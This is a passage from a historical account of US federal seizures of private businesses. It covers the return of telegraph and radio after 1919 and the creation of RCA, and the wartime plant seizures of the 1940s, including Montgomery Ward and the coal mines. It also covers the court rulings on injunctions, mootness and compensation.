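AT&T accepted $9.3 million, giving up about $4 million of its claim to avoid a long audit. The companies made no claims for undermaintenance, and by the end of 1920 Burleson had settled with all but a few small ones. His main opponent was the Mackay group, which owned the Postal Telegraph system. He had awarded it $1.68 million for the year, but its lines had earned $3.8 million under federal control, and the group kept it all. In 1921 the government was suing for the difference.

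People with injury claims did worse than those with claims from the railroads. Congress had not agreed to suits over the government's operation of the wires, so the courts held that an injured person could not sue the government. They also barred suits against the company, because it had not been running the line.

### How the radio stations changed owners

When the United States entered the war in 1917, the Navy took over every radio station the government did not already own, as the magazine Radio Broadcast recounted in 1922. Daniels told the House committee in 1918 that the president had acted under the Radio Act of 1912. The most powerful private stations included those of the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America (American Marconi), a subsidiary of the British Marconi company.

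Daniels backed a bill to keep radio under Navy control permanently. American Marconi and the amateur operators' allies in the radio leagues opposed it. According to the trade publication TWICE, Daniels and his radio specialist, Commander Hooper, tacitly conceded to the committee that government control would hold back invention. Congress shelved the bill, so the Navy would have to return the stations, and the largest would go back to a company under British influence.

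After the Armistice, British Marconi tried to buy 24 Alexanderson alternators from the American company General Electric for just over $3 million. These machines generated continuous radio waves strong enough to cross an ocean reliably. British Marconi wanted exclusive use of them, and Britain already dominated the world's undersea cables. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how naval officers stopped the sale and what followed.

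Hooper warned Daniels, who put Rear Admiral Bullard in charge of naval communications. On April 7 and 8, 1919, Bullard and Hooper met General Electric's directors in New York and asked them not to sell. Bullard also told Owen Young, one of the directors, that President Wilson was interested in the matter. Hooper wrote in Radio Broadcast that Young became convinced selling would be unpatriotic. The directors broke off the talks, although no law prevented the sale. Wilson's part is less certain because it came to light only in 1929, after he and Bullard had died, and Howeth found no record of the instructions Bullard received from Daniels.

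General Electric had spent over $1 million on a machine with no buyer. The Navy officers suggested that it set up an American company to use the alternators. By May 30 they had helped draft an agreement in which the Navy promised to urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly of long-range radio. Daniels would not sign it without consulting his colleagues and Congress, because it appeared to create a monopoly, and General Electric went ahead without him.

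The new venture needed stations and trained staff, and American Marconi had both. On May 12 Young had proposed to Edward Nally, who ran American Marconi, that his company join. Nally could see that the Navy was determined to remove British influence and that American Marconi would otherwise face a new competitor. He and a General Electric lawyer then spent two months in England negotiating for the British-owned shares. The British directors feared that Congress might ban foreign control of American radio stations. The Navy was also still running American Marconi's stations, which probably weakened the directors' bargaining position. On September 5 they sold 364,826 shares to General Electric.

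The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was incorporated in Delaware on October 17, 1919, and took over American Marconi's business on November 20. American Marconi's remaining investors exchanged their holdings for RCA stock, and its employees kept their jobs. Nally became RCA's president and Young its chairman. RCA's charter required every director and officer to be an American citizen and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the voting stock. In January 1920, at RCA's invitation, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at board meetings.

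The Navy gave up the stations on March 1, 1920, the same day the railroads returned to private control, and RCA began transatlantic service at once. Its license to use General Electric's patents gave it a near monopoly of long-distance radio from the United States. Daniels had wanted the Navy to hold such a monopoly, but it went to a private company, although an admiral attended RCA's board meetings.

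### Smith & Wesson

The government took the Smith & Wesson factory because its owners rejected a labor ruling. The National War Labor Board, which settled disputes in war industries, announced the ruling in August 1918. According to the newspaper report *Workers Allowed to Form Unions*, the board upheld the employees' right to organize and bargain collectively. The company was to reinstate, with back pay, anyone it had dismissed in violation of the ruling's principles.

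The company refused. *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest* quotes the company's letter to the secretary of war, which contrasted its record of industrial peace with the board's "fantastic method" of dealing with employees. Wilson approved the seizure, and the War Department took the factory on September 13. He was also condemning strikers who had defied the board, and the New Zealand Herald's *Disloyal Strikers* (1918) presented the seizure as evidence that he would be as firm with employers as with workers.

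A government-owned corporation replaced the company's managers in running the factory, whereas Burleson left the owners' officers in charge of the telephone lines. According to Justice Frankfurter's dates, the government held the factory for twenty weeks and returned it on January 31, 1919, less than three months after the Armistice.

### Why the endings differed

The government had seized Smith & Wesson to keep it producing weapons on the board's terms. The Armistice ended the urgent need for weapons, and therefore the reason to hold the factory, whether or not the company had accepted the board's award.

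Congress had to pass a new law to return the wires on July 31, because the resolution's time limit depended on a peace treaty that the Senate had not approved. It could act quickly because state commissions were ready to resume regulating the companies and AT&T had kept the Bell System together. Only the rates needed a temporary rule, while the railroads needed far more legislation.

Simply ending federal control on a set date would have returned the radio stations to a company that Navy officers considered a security risk, so they worked to replace its British shareholders while the Navy still held the stations. They persuaded an American manufacturer to buy the shares and did not use any power of seizure.

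## Plant seizures in the Second World War, 1941–1945

In 1918 the War Department took over Smith & Wesson because the company had defied a federal labor ruling. During the Second World War President Franklin Roosevelt seized dozens of businesses, and he used the power against unions as well as owners. He made the first seizure six months before the United States entered the war, without citing any act of Congress.

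### Three grounds for taking a plant

In the spring of 1941 the union at North American Aviation's aircraft plant in Inglewood, California, wanted 75 cents an hour and a 10-cent raise for more skilled workers. The company refused. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2025), union leaders had agreed that any raise would date back to May 1 if nobody went on strike. The night shift struck anyway on June 4.

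Five days later, in *Executive Order 8773*, Roosevelt (1941) directed the secretary of war to seize and run the plant. He relied on his May 27 proclamation of an unlimited national emergency, which had asked workers and employers in defense production to put the nation's needs first. *Army Takes Over Plant*, a June 1941 wire report on Papers Past, records Attorney General Robert Jackson's argument that events at Inglewood looked more like an insurrection than a strike. The comparison helped the president because he had clearer authority to put down an insurrection than to take over a factory in peacetime. The Army's commander in the area telegraphed Washington, "Strike broken wide open. Employees streaming in." A newspaper photograph caption at Calisphere (1941) reports that nearly all the strikers were back at work by June 11.

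In October 1941 Roosevelt ordered the Army into the plants of Air Associates, an aircraft parts maker in Bendix, New Jersey. He invoked "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as commander in chief, but named no particular law. The Army's official historians later traced the authority to Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, which was mainly a draft law. Judge Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945) that Section 9 allowed the government to seize a plant only after it had placed an order for munitions and the contractor had refused to fill it. The section was therefore better suited to owners who refused orders than to strikes at companies that wanted to fill them.

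The War Labor Disputes Act gave the president a broader power. It grew out of the coal strikes of 1943, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*, and people often called it the Smith-Connally Act after its sponsors. The U.S. Congress (1943) passed it over Roosevelt's veto on June 25. Section 3 covered any plant, mine or facility equipped to manufacture, produce or mine things that might be useful in the war, whether or not the government had ordered anything from it. The president had to investigate and then proclaim three findings:

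- a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted the plant's operation;
- the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort;
- the government had to take the plant to keep it running.

Congress also required the government to keep the wages and working conditions it found in seized plants, unless the National War Labor Board, which decided wartime labor disputes, ordered a change and the president approved it. Anyone who encouraged or financed a strike in a seized plant risked a year in prison and a $5,000 fine, but a worker who simply stopped working committed no crime. In private war plants, a union had to give 30 days' notice of a serious dispute, after which the workers voted by secret ballot on whether to allow a stoppage.

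### The 60-day rule

Congress required the government to return a seized plant "as soon as practicable", and no more than sixty days after its productive efficiency was restored. The rule also applied to plants the government already held. Once the president proclaimed the end of hostilities, the government could seize no more plants and had to stop operating those it still held within six months. President Truman issued that proclamation on December 31, 1946, so the act lapsed in mid-1947, according to Chan Robles' *Act June 25, 1943, Ch. 144, 57 Stat. 163*.

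The 60-day limit allowed the government to hold a plant for longer than 60 days, because it ran only from the moment the plant regained the efficiency it had before "the taking of possession". The government usually took a plant during a strike, when it was producing little or nothing. When Roosevelt (1944) ordered the seizure of a group of plants in Toledo, Ohio, in November of that year, he used the level before the strike instead. Suppose a factory made 100 engines a day before a strike and 10 during it, and the Army got production back up to 80. Read literally, the act would start the 60 days almost as soon as the Army arrived, while under the Toledo order they would not yet have started.

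Roosevelt's reading was more sensible, since Congress is unlikely to have meant to use a plant on strike as the baseline. But he also let the secretary of war decide when a plant had recovered, so the official who held the plant decided when the 60 days began. Section 3 contained no procedure for owners to challenge that decision.

### How the Army took and returned a plant

John Ohly, who dealt with seizures in the War Department's Labor Branch, gives the fullest account of the Army's procedure in *Industrialists in Olive Drab*. The Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), drew heavily on the manuscript that became Ohly's book.

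A seizure usually began when a labor board gave up on a dispute. Roosevelt created the National Defense Mediation Board in March 1941 to hear disputes and recommend terms. After Pearl Harbor, union and business leaders promised that there would be no strikes or lockouts during the war. In January 1942, Roosevelt replaced the mediation board with the War Labor Board. The new board issued what it called orders, but a federal appeals court described its action as "at most, advisory". If a company or union defied the board, it could only refer the case to the president.

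After that the government could move quickly. The War Department recommended the Air Associates seizure on October 30, 1941, and Roosevelt signed the order within hours. Colonel Roy M. Jones, who headed the Air Forces' procurement office for the eastern states, took possession the next morning. According to *Time*, 2,100 soldiers came with machine guns and fixed bayonets. Such a show of force was unusual. Willcox and Landis describe a typical seizure as involving a flag, a few placards and a handful of officers in the first days.

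When a strike had caused the seizure, the president normally told the secretary of war to let the company's managers keep running the plant "to the maximum degree possible". He left out that instruction when the company itself had refused to comply. The government could then replace uncooperative managers or bar them from the building.

The Army next had to establish what wages and working conditions were in force, because it had to preserve them. This was difficult, since the two sides were often fighting about those conditions. In those cases the Army put the War Labor Board's decision into effect. The board wrote its decisions in general terms, expecting companies and unions to work out the details, and conditions had sometimes changed before the Army arrived, so officers often had to ask the board what it meant.

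Managers and unions each tried to use the Army against the other. Managers saw a chance to punish strike leaders and tighten discipline, while unions hoped to get rid of unfriendly supervisors and settle old grievances. In some tense cases the Army required managers to submit any serious punishment for approval, but it usually dropped the requirement after a few days. It generally declined to ask the War Labor Board for new terms unless both sides wanted them.

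Besides the criminal penalties, officials could pressure workers by asking courts for injunctions or asking draft boards to reconsider their deferments. When machinists in one 1944 dispute refused to work overtime, the government's economic stabilization office denied them extra gasoline coupons.

Before the Army left a plant, its labor officer was supposed to see that the union received the dues collected from workers' pay, that grievances were settled and, if possible, that the two sides signed a contract. He then met union officials to explain the withdrawal and urge them to avoid another stoppage. The Army preferred to hand over the plant at the end of a shift if the government was paying for production, but could do so mid-shift if the company was paying.

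The government could withdraw from a seized plant without a labor settlement. In December 1941 an adviser to the secretary of war recommended leaving Air Associates by the end of the month whether or not the company had reached an agreement with its union. The country was now at war, and the department had more urgent work.

### Who kept the profits

Owners fared differently under the Army's two ways of paying for production. Where the company's managers stayed and the company paid the bills with its own money, the owners largely kept the profits and bore the losses, so some seizures changed little in the company's accounts. Willcox and Landis warned that workers might regard this as a sham, with the same employer profiting from their return to work. They proposed that future governments appoint a manager with no connection to either side.

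Where government money paid a plant's bills, officials had to decide which expenses it could lawfully cover. If the company had caused the seizure by rejecting a board decision, the president could order officials to use the plant's net operating income to pay the overdue raises its owners had refused. There was no clear rule for businesses that lost money under government operation, and the Supreme Court did not make the government bear such a loss until 1951, in a coal company's case.

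Seized companies still paid federal, state and local taxes. A worker who was injured through negligence during a seizure and had no workers' compensation could still sue the private company. During federal control of the railroads in the First World War, the private companies had not been liable for such injuries.

### When the owners would not cooperate

Federal officials certified a union as the workers' representative at Air Associates in 1941, but the company's managers kept challenging the certification. The Air Forces threatened to cancel the company's contracts, with no effect, and then found that they could not quickly get the parts elsewhere. After the seizure, the War Department pressed the board of directors to replace the managers, and the directors reluctantly agreed. The new president met with the union but conceded little more than the old one had until December 26, when the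 two sides signed a contract. The Army left three days later. Within three months the company was behind on production again, and it improved only after the old managers regained control in April 1942. The Army had secured the union contract, but the record suggests that it had not found better people to run the plant.

S. A. Woods, a Boston machinery company, was a harder case because its president and vice president together held a controlling interest, so no board of directors could remove them. The company had one plant making woodworking machinery and another making shells for the Army. On August 1, 1942, the War Labor Board directed it to accept three union demands: arbitration of disputes, a provision for changes in production rates, and a maintenance-of-membership clause, which required union members to stay in the union while the contract lasted. The company refused. According to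 HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston*, Harry Dodge of S. A. Woods told the press that defying the board was defending democracy.

Roosevelt ordered the seizure on August 19, although the shell plant was in full production. The union had not gone on strike because the board had promised to enforce its ruling. Robert Patterson, the acting secretary of war, thought the government had to show that neither a company nor a union could defy the board. The Army therefore took the plant to prevent the strike that would probably have followed if the government had done nothing.

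The Army could not persuade the owners to sign the contract or help run the plant. It also doubted that it could impose the board's terms itself, since the workers would be on the federal payroll. It was unclear whether the government could make federal employees remain in a union, or spend public money on back pay that the company had agreed to before the seizure. In late September the department had the Murray Company of Texas, which made machinery for processing cotton, run the plant as the government's agent. As a private employer, Murray could sign the contract that the owners had rejected.

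Murray ran the business for the rest of the war. The Army eventually had enough shells from cheaper suppliers, and its Ordnance Department repeatedly proposed ending the contract. By then, though, the lumber industry was short of woodworking machinery, which Murray was reluctant to make unless it could also keep the more profitable shell work. Patterson and the Labor Branch worried that closing the plant would damage the government's labor policy. Until after the victory in Europe, the Ordnance Department had to keep buying shells it did not need. The owners got the plant back at the end of August 1945.

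On its face, the 60-day rule required the government to return the Woods plant two years earlier than it did. The rule covered plants seized because of a threatened strike, and this one had never stopped producing. Unless it had become less efficient under Murray, the deadline would have passed on August 24, 1943, sixty days after the act became law. The owners had still not accepted the union's terms, so returning the plant would have rewarded them for holding out. The War Department never again had another company operate a seized plant.

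### Plants the war did not need

In November 1943 Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over thirteen leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, some of which were making leather for pocketbooks. Skilled workers had left the tanneries' existing union to form their own and had ignored both the War Labor Board and a personal appeal from the president. When the tanneries reopened two days after the seizure, 82 percent of the workforce came back. The new union joined the American Federation of Labor in early December. The Army took the opportunity to leave before the board had decided the dispute, and the strike did not resume.

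In February 1944 the Army took over seven textile mills in Fall River, Massachusetts, that made luxury goods for civilians. Other mills in the city, which were not involved in the dispute, were producing military netting. Ohly wrote in a memo about the tanneries that the seizure was a way to enforce the ban on strikes and the board's orders, and that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". The War Department thought a civilian agency should handle such cases but failed to persuade the White House.

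Philadelphia's transit system carried workers to the city's war plants. On August 1, 1944, white employees stopped the streetcars and buses to protest the training of eight Black workers as motormen, a job the company had reserved for white men. Two days later Roosevelt ordered in the Army, which enforced the federal policy against discrimination that the strikers had rejected. Officers warned strikers that they could lose their jobs and draft deferments, and the strike ended within days. The Army withdrew in about two weeks. In *United States v. McMenamin*, a prosecution of strike leaders, a federal court in Pennsylvania held that the 1943 act's ban on encouraging strikes at seized businesses applied even if the president had seized them under other authority.

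### Montgomery Ward

The government's hardest opponent was Montgomery Ward, a retailer that sold about $600 million worth of goods a year to some 30 million customers, many of them farmers, by mail and through more than 600 shops. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and Roosevelt's New Deal. In 1942, according to Waxman and Weitzman, he accepted a contract with the union at the company's Chicago warehouse only after the president personally ordered him to.

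The contract was due for renewal the following year. Avery refused to renew it, arguing that the union no longer represented most of the workers. The War Labor Board told the company to extend the old contract until the workers could vote. The company refused, and on April 12, 1944, the workers went on strike.

Avery's lawyers had a serious argument that the 1943 act did not apply to Ward, because it covered businesses equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining" and Ward mostly sold goods. Attorney General Francis Biddle answered that the company supplied the nation's farms and had itself claimed to be essential in order to obtain scarce materials. It had received tens of thousands of government priority ratings. Biddle also argued that the president's wartime constitutional powers, taken together, let him act against labor disputes that threatened the war effort, even if the act did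 not apply. On April 25 Roosevelt ordered the secretary of commerce to take over the Chicago properties, citing the Constitution and the laws in general, as he had with Air Associates.

The Commerce Department had no troops, so it borrowed soldiers from the Army. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had begged Roosevelt not to send the Army to work as shop clerks. The Cincinnati Enquirer printed a photograph of two soldiers fixing the commerce secretary's notice to a door. On the morning of April 27, Avery walked into his office, found Attorney General Biddle there and refused to leave his chair. Biddle told the soldiers to remove him. Avery shouted "You New Dealer!" at Biddle, and two soldiers carried him out of the building with his arms folded. A photograph of them carrying him appeared on front pages across the country.

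A Gallup poll published on May 6 found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. The House of Representatives, facing an election that year, set up a committee to investigate. Officials had gained little control of the company, since Avery could still manage most of it by telephone. The union won a National Labor Relations Board election at the warehouse, and on May 9, after two weeks, the government gave the property back. The seizure had resolved only whether the union had a majority, and Avery still refused to renew the contract.

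That month the government also took Ward's Hummer plant in Springfield, Illinois, which made carburetors, propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft. The government was still running the plant the following January. The 1943 act applied much more clearly to the factory than to the stores.

In December 1944 the War Labor Board sent its disputes with Ward back to Roosevelt. The War Department objected to running a mail-order business and warned that doing so would hurt the Army's reputation and divert soldiers from the fighting. White House officials replied that the Commerce Department had already failed at the job. On December 28 the Army took over Ward properties in nine cities, from Jamaica, New York, to Portland, Oregon.

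This time the government had to run Ward over its managers' opposition. Officers impounded company records, dismissed store managers and senior supervisors, and extended the seizure to places with no labor dispute because the rest of the business depended on them. They let the union use company bulletin boards, which Ward had refused to allow, after the National Labor Relations Board ruled on the question. They also gave the union individual workers' wage rates, after the Justice Department advised that doing so would not change the terms of employment.

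The government sued on the day it took possession, asking a federal court in Chicago to declare the seizure lawful and to stop Ward's officers from interfering. The Army held back on the union's main demands for fear of harming the government's case. On January 27, 1945, Judge Sullivan ruled for the company. He found no definition of "production" that included distribution in the several dictionaries he checked. He thought Congress had chosen section 3's words with care and had not authorized the seizure of a retailer. On the constitutional argument, he accepted that a president could take supplies in an emergency too urgent to wait for Congress, but he ruled that Roosevelt had no such power over Ward.

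The court let the Army keep the stores while the government appealed the ruling, but the Army could do little for the union in the meantime. In June 1945 a divided appeals court reversed the decision. The majority held that "production" in the act included handling and transporting goods, which was much of Ward's business, so it did not have to decide the constitutional question. The Army could now carry out the board's orders, although a dispute over what to do with the company's revenue still slowed it.

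When Japan surrendered in August, the War Department asked to leave at once. The Labor Department and the attorney general objected, and the War Department stayed for two more months, by which time the workers had most of what the union had sought. The government returned the stores at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945.

### How a return can end a lawsuit

Ward had meanwhile asked the Supreme Court to review the appeals court's decision. The Court received the government's response on October 19, the day after Ward got its stores back. On November 5 the Court agreed to take the case, but only to set aside the appeals court's judgment and order the lower court to dismiss the suit as moot.

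A case is moot when a ruling would no longer affect the dispute between the parties. The government had asked for a declaration that it lawfully possessed Ward's property and an order protecting that possession. Once it had given up the property, neither would have had any effect. The case over the first seizure had ended the same way. A judge heard the government's request for an injunction in the spring of 1944, but the government returned the Chicago properties before the judge ruled, so the court dismissed the case.

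The government therefore controlled when owners could get a ruling. It could keep a business while the litigation went well and return it before a court ruled against it. That is probably not why it left in 1945, since the War Department had wanted to leave since August and the government had won its appeal. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would likely have won in the Supreme Court too, at least on the meaning of the statute. The dismissal erased the government's victory on appeal along with the company's chance to reverse it. But it still left later presidents and owners with no binding judgment from any court above the trial court on whether the seizure was legal.

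Owners who sue for money are in a better position, because the government still owes them after it returns the property. The owners of the Kimball laundry could therefore still win in 1949, although the Army had left their plant in 1946. But those cases mostly decide how much the government owes, and a court may be able to settle that without deciding whether the president had the power to take the property.

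### How many seizures, and for how long

Published counts of seizures differ in what they include. Blackman's *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (1967) lists 71 presidential seizures, probably including some from the First World War and the Korean War, since its title is not limited to one war. Waxman and Weitzman's figure of more than four dozen covers only labor disputes in the Second World War. Blackman's separate list of 49 seizures is a different count, covering those that involved enforcing contested rulings. Neither Blackman's 71 nor Waxman and Weitzman's figure includes seizures for other reasons, such as late deliveries. Justice Frankfurter found eight of these in the Second World War period.

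The total also depends on what counts as one seizure. One order in November 1944 covered Willys-Overland Motors and several other Toledo companies, and the Salem order covered thirteen tanneries. Montgomery Ward could count as two seizures or three, depending on whether the Hummer plant is counted separately.

The time the government held each business varied even more:

| Business | Who had refused to comply | Time held |
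|---|---|---|
| North American Aviation | Strikers | 23 days |
| Air Associates | Company | 59 days |
| S. A. Woods | Company | About 3 years |
| Salem tanneries | Breakaway union | A few weeks |
| Montgomery Ward, first seizure | Company | 2 weeks |
| Philadelphia transit | Strikers | About 2 weeks |
| Montgomery Ward, second seizure | Company | 294 days |

In the best-documented cases, which are not a random sample, the three longest seizures were all of companies that had rejected the government's terms.

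## Coal mines and railroads under government possession, 1943–1952

The government could leave a seized war plant within weeks once the strikers went back to work and settled with the owner. Coal miners and railroad workers bargained for most of their industries at once, and their disputes could take far longer to settle. The government held most of the country's soft-coal mines for more than a year from May 1943, apart from a gap that October, and again from May 1946. It also took over the national railroads four times between 1943 and 1952.

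### Four strikes and a contract, 1943–44

On May 1, 1943, Roosevelt directed the secretary of the interior to take over every coal mine where miners had stopped work or threatened to. The secretary took over most of the country's coal mines the same day, but the miners refused to work without a contract, even for the government. Their union, the United Mine Workers, was run almost single-handedly by its president, John L. Lewis. In *Government and Labor*, a history of the postwar coal disputes, Brinley (1967) treats the miners' refusal as the reason the government later had to bargain directly with Lewis.

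The coal wage dispute lasted a year and included four general strikes, according to *Coal Wage Agreement*, a May 1944 wire report on Papers Past. The government reached an agreement with the anthracite miners, and owners representing 70 percent of the bituminous industry then signed a similar contract. That contract paid $8.50 a day, including pay for underground travel time. The War Labor Board approved the contract on May 20, and the government gave up the mines a month later.

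### The Krug–Lewis agreement

In 1945 Lewis asked the soft-coal mine owners for a royalty of 10 cents a ton to pay for a miners' welfare fund. TIME's *Labor Deal in Coal* reported that he dropped the demand in return for raises averaging about $1.25 to $1.30 a day and more vacation pay. Brinley thinks the union did not want to be seen striking over a welfare fund during the war. The war was over by the time the contract ran out on April 1, 1946. Lewis put the fund ahead of wages, the owners refused to agree to it, and the mines closed.

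The owners offered to have an impartial commission study the miners' health. If a welfare program resulted, they wanted an independent body such as the American Red Cross to run it, while the union wanted complete control. After a month only about 200 of the country's 4,200 mines were producing coal. Railroads cut passenger service by half, and power companies reduced output across much of the East. On May 10 the owners' chief negotiator, Charles O'Neill, agreed to a fund "in principle" at a White House meeting, but his committee then rejected the concession. President Truman seized the mines on May 21.

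Truman's order produced very little coal. By May 27 only 227 of the 4,109 seized mines were working. Two days later Julius Krug, the secretary of the interior, signed a contract with Lewis, and the strike ended.

The Krug–Lewis agreement gave the miners most of what the owners had refused. Wieck (1947), in *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest*, a collection of documents on the dispute, describes its main terms:

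- A welfare and retirement fund, to which the mines paid 5 cents a ton. It covered sickness, disability, retirement and death. The government and the union each named one trustee, and those two chose a third.
- A medical and hospital fund, paid for by deductions from wages. The companies had previously controlled this money, and now the union's trustees did.
- A federal mine safety code. Federal inspectors had gained the right to enter a mine without the owner's consent only in 1941, and they still could not enforce their recommendations. Under the agreement the government could act against a manager who was slow to correct violations, and a committee of miners could have workers removed from a dangerous area.

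The government also let the price of coal rise by about 40 cents a ton to help cover the cost. The owners had no part in the contract, which was to last only for "the period of Government possession", but it also influenced terms at mines outside government control. In early June the hard-coal owners of Pennsylvania, whose mines the government had not seized that year, settled a strike of 75,000 miners on very similar terms, including a welfare fund, according to Press' *Mine Dispute Ended* (1946), a New Zealand newspaper report.

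### Why the strike injunction stood

In October 1946 Lewis asked to reopen the contract. The 1945 agreement with the owners had allowed either side to call a conference on ten days' notice, and to end the contract if fifteen days of talks failed to produce an agreement. Lewis claimed that the Krug–Lewis agreement had kept this clause. The government answered that its contract ran until it returned the mines, and advised him to negotiate with the owners. On November 15 Lewis announced that the contract would end at midnight on November 20.

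The government sued on November 18. Without hearing from the union, Judge Alan Goldsborough of the federal district court in Washington ordered it to stop encouraging a strike. The miners started walking out that day. The union ignored the order and did not ask the court to lift it, and by November 20 mines that supplied most of the country's soft coal were idle. On December 4 Goldsborough fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million for contempt of court. Three days later the union sent the miners back to work.

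Lewis had a strong legal defense. The Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labor disputes, so a private mine owner could not have obtained the order. But in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (March 1947), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the ban did not apply when the government was the employer. Chief Justice Fred Vinson relied on an old rule that a general law does not take away the government's existing rights unless Congress says so expressly. He added that the act covered disputes between "persons," a word that ordinarily does not include the government. Its House sponsor, Fiorello LaGuardia, had told Congress in 1932 that he could not see how the bill would affect the United States.

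The miners therefore lost their protection only if they worked for the government. The union pointed out that the same managers still ran the mines, that the companies paid the taxes, and that the profits and losses belonged to the companies under the government's regulations. Vinson thought these arrangements had little to do with who employed the miners. The government had bargained with the union over wages, safety and vacations, and could dismiss any manager. Lewis himself had written of the "400,000 men who now serve the Government" and called the owners "strangers" to the contract.

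Justice Frankfurter disagreed, arguing that Congress had used the 1932 act to remove a whole class of disputes from the courts, whoever the parties were. Attorneys general had claimed an emergency to obtain the injunctions that did most to provoke the act, including the 1922 order against the railroad shop workers. Justice Frank Murphy, who dissented, wrote that the dispute "survives the seizure and is still very much alive", with the owners on one side and the miners on the other.

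Frankfurter's history is persuasive, but under the majority's reading, a president who could not get an injunction against a strike at a private mine could get one by taking possession of the mine first. The Taft–Hartley Act, which Congress passed in June 1947, let the government obtain a temporary injunction in a national emergency without seizing anything.

The Court gave a second reason for upholding the punishment, and Frankfurter accepted this reason. Even if the 1932 act had applied, Goldsborough could order everyone to keep things as they were while he decided whether it did. A union that disobeyed in the meantime could be punished however the question was settled.

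The justices upheld Lewis's fine but thought the union's was too large to impose outright. They fined the union $700,000 for what it had already done. It would owe the other $2.8 million only if it failed, within five days of the Court's formal order, to withdraw its notice ending the contract. Lewis withdrew the notice on March 19, and the government returned $2.8 million in securities in April.

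### Back to the owners without a contract

The Court's ruling kept the miners under the government's contract, but they still had no contract with the owners. The government's power to operate the mines under the War Labor Disputes Act would expire on June 30, 1947. In April its coal administrator told both sides that he would not ask Congress to extend it.

The owners were divided despite the deadline. Northern and western companies and the steel firms that owned mines, which together produced about 65 percent of the country's coal, were willing to talk by January. Southern owners refused to talk until the Supreme Court had ruled and Congress had acted on new labor legislation. Lewis told a Senate committee that the owners were content with government possession because they had made record profits in 1946. He was not a neutral witness, but the terms of the seizure did leave the profits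 with the companies.

On March 25 a coal-dust explosion killed 111 men in a mine at Centralia, Illinois, that was in government possession but still managed by the coal company. Lewis blamed Krug for not enforcing the safety code and called a week of mourning, which stopped work across the industry. Krug then closed 518 mines that inspectors considered dangerous. Lewis replied that, by the inspectors' own reports, only two of the 2,531 mines in government hands were safe. A federal investigation found the Centralia company willfully negligent, and the company was fined $1,000, the maximum under Illinois law.

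Negotiations broke down again in early June, as both sides waited to see whether the Taft–Hartley Act would pass. It became law over Truman's veto on June 23, and within three days 250,000 miners had stopped work in protest. On June 30 the government returned the mines to their owners without a contract. The miners had just started a ten-day vacation, which gave the negotiators until July 8, and the northern owners signed that day. The southern owners had to choose between that contract and none, and signed the next day.

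The private contract kept the main parts of the Krug–Lewis agreement and improved on several:

| | Government contract, 1946 | Owners' contract, 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the welfare fund | 5 cents a ton | 10 cents a ton |
| Trustees | One from the government, one from the union, one chosen by both | Equal numbers from the owners and the union |
| Safety | Federal code | Stronger code |

The union also got rid of the strike penalties in earlier contracts, and miners promised to work only when "able and willing". Its main losses came from Congress, whose Taft–Hartley Act kept it from running the welfare fund alone or bargaining for foremen. Brinley concludes that, apart from what the new law prohibited, the owners had accepted the demands they rejected in March 1946.

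The government had not tried to make its terms permanent. But Willcox and Landis observed that once officials raise wages during a seizure, owners can hardly cut them afterward, so the official wage becomes the minimum for private bargaining. They hesitantly recommended that the government leave wages alone while it held a business. Payments to the welfare fund followed the same pattern. They had been 5 cents a ton under the government, and in March 1950, after another strike, the owners agreed to raise them from 20 to 30 cents, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike*.

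### Whose losses? The *Pewee* case

The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine from May 1 to October 12, 1943, and the company sued for its whole operating loss during that period, $36,128.96. The Court of Claims awarded $2,241.26, about 6 percent of the claim. The award covered the cost of changes the War Labor Board had called for, which were a bigger vacation allowance and refunds of charges such as miners' lamp rent. Pewee accepted the award, and the government appealed.

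In 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the government's argument that it had never really taken the mine. Mine officials had been required to act as the government's agents, the American flag flew over every mine, and placards read "United States Property". Officials had also appealed to the miners to dig coal as a public duty. Justice Hugo Black refused to assume that all this had been "a mere sham or pretense". He thought the point was almost settled by the 1947 ruling against the miners' union, which had treated the miners as government employees.

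The justices divided four to one to four over compensation. Normally the government would have owed the value of using the mine, as it had for the Kimball laundry, but Pewee had neither asked for that nor proved an amount. Black, writing for four justices, held that whoever runs a business is entitled to its profits and must bear its losses, unless the owner agrees otherwise. This applied even if the company would have lost more without the seizure.

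Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote for the award but rejected Black's rule. He thought that rule would be disastrous when the government had to take over a railroad or mine that had been losing money for years. Where the owners kept running the business for the government, he would make the government pay only for losses it had caused. The vacation pay and refunds qualified because, on the lower court's findings, Pewee had no legal or business need to pay them.

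Justice Harold Burton and three others would have awarded the company nothing. They agreed that the government had taken the mine, but saw no evidence that this had left the company worse off. The strike might have continued if the government had stayed out, and the lower court had not found that Pewee could have reopened without making the same concessions. Burton relied on the case of the Marion & Rye Valley Railway, which had also lost nothing when the government took it over on paper.

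| Opinion | Votes | Operating losses the government must pay | Result for Pewee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4 | All of them, unless the owner agreed to bear them | Possibly $36,128.96, had it appealed |
| Reed | 1 | Those the government caused | $2,241.26 |
| Burton | 4 | None, unless the owner shows that the taking cost it money | $0 |

If a strike would have cost a mine $50,000, and the mine instead lost $20,000 under government operation, Black would have had the government pay the $20,000, while Burton would have said that the seizure saved the owner $30,000. Burton's comparison is closer to the usual measure of compensation, the owner's loss. But it requires a court to guess how a strike would have ended, which the government's intervention made impossible to know. No opinion on losses had five votes, so an owner could rely on *Pewee* with confidence only for extra costs that the government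 itself had imposed.

### The railroad that would not settle

The government held one small railroad, the Toledo, Peoria & Western in Illinois, for most of the Second World War. Its owners and union would not compromise. According to Willcox and Landis, a government official ran the line much as a court-appointed receiver runs a bankrupt company.

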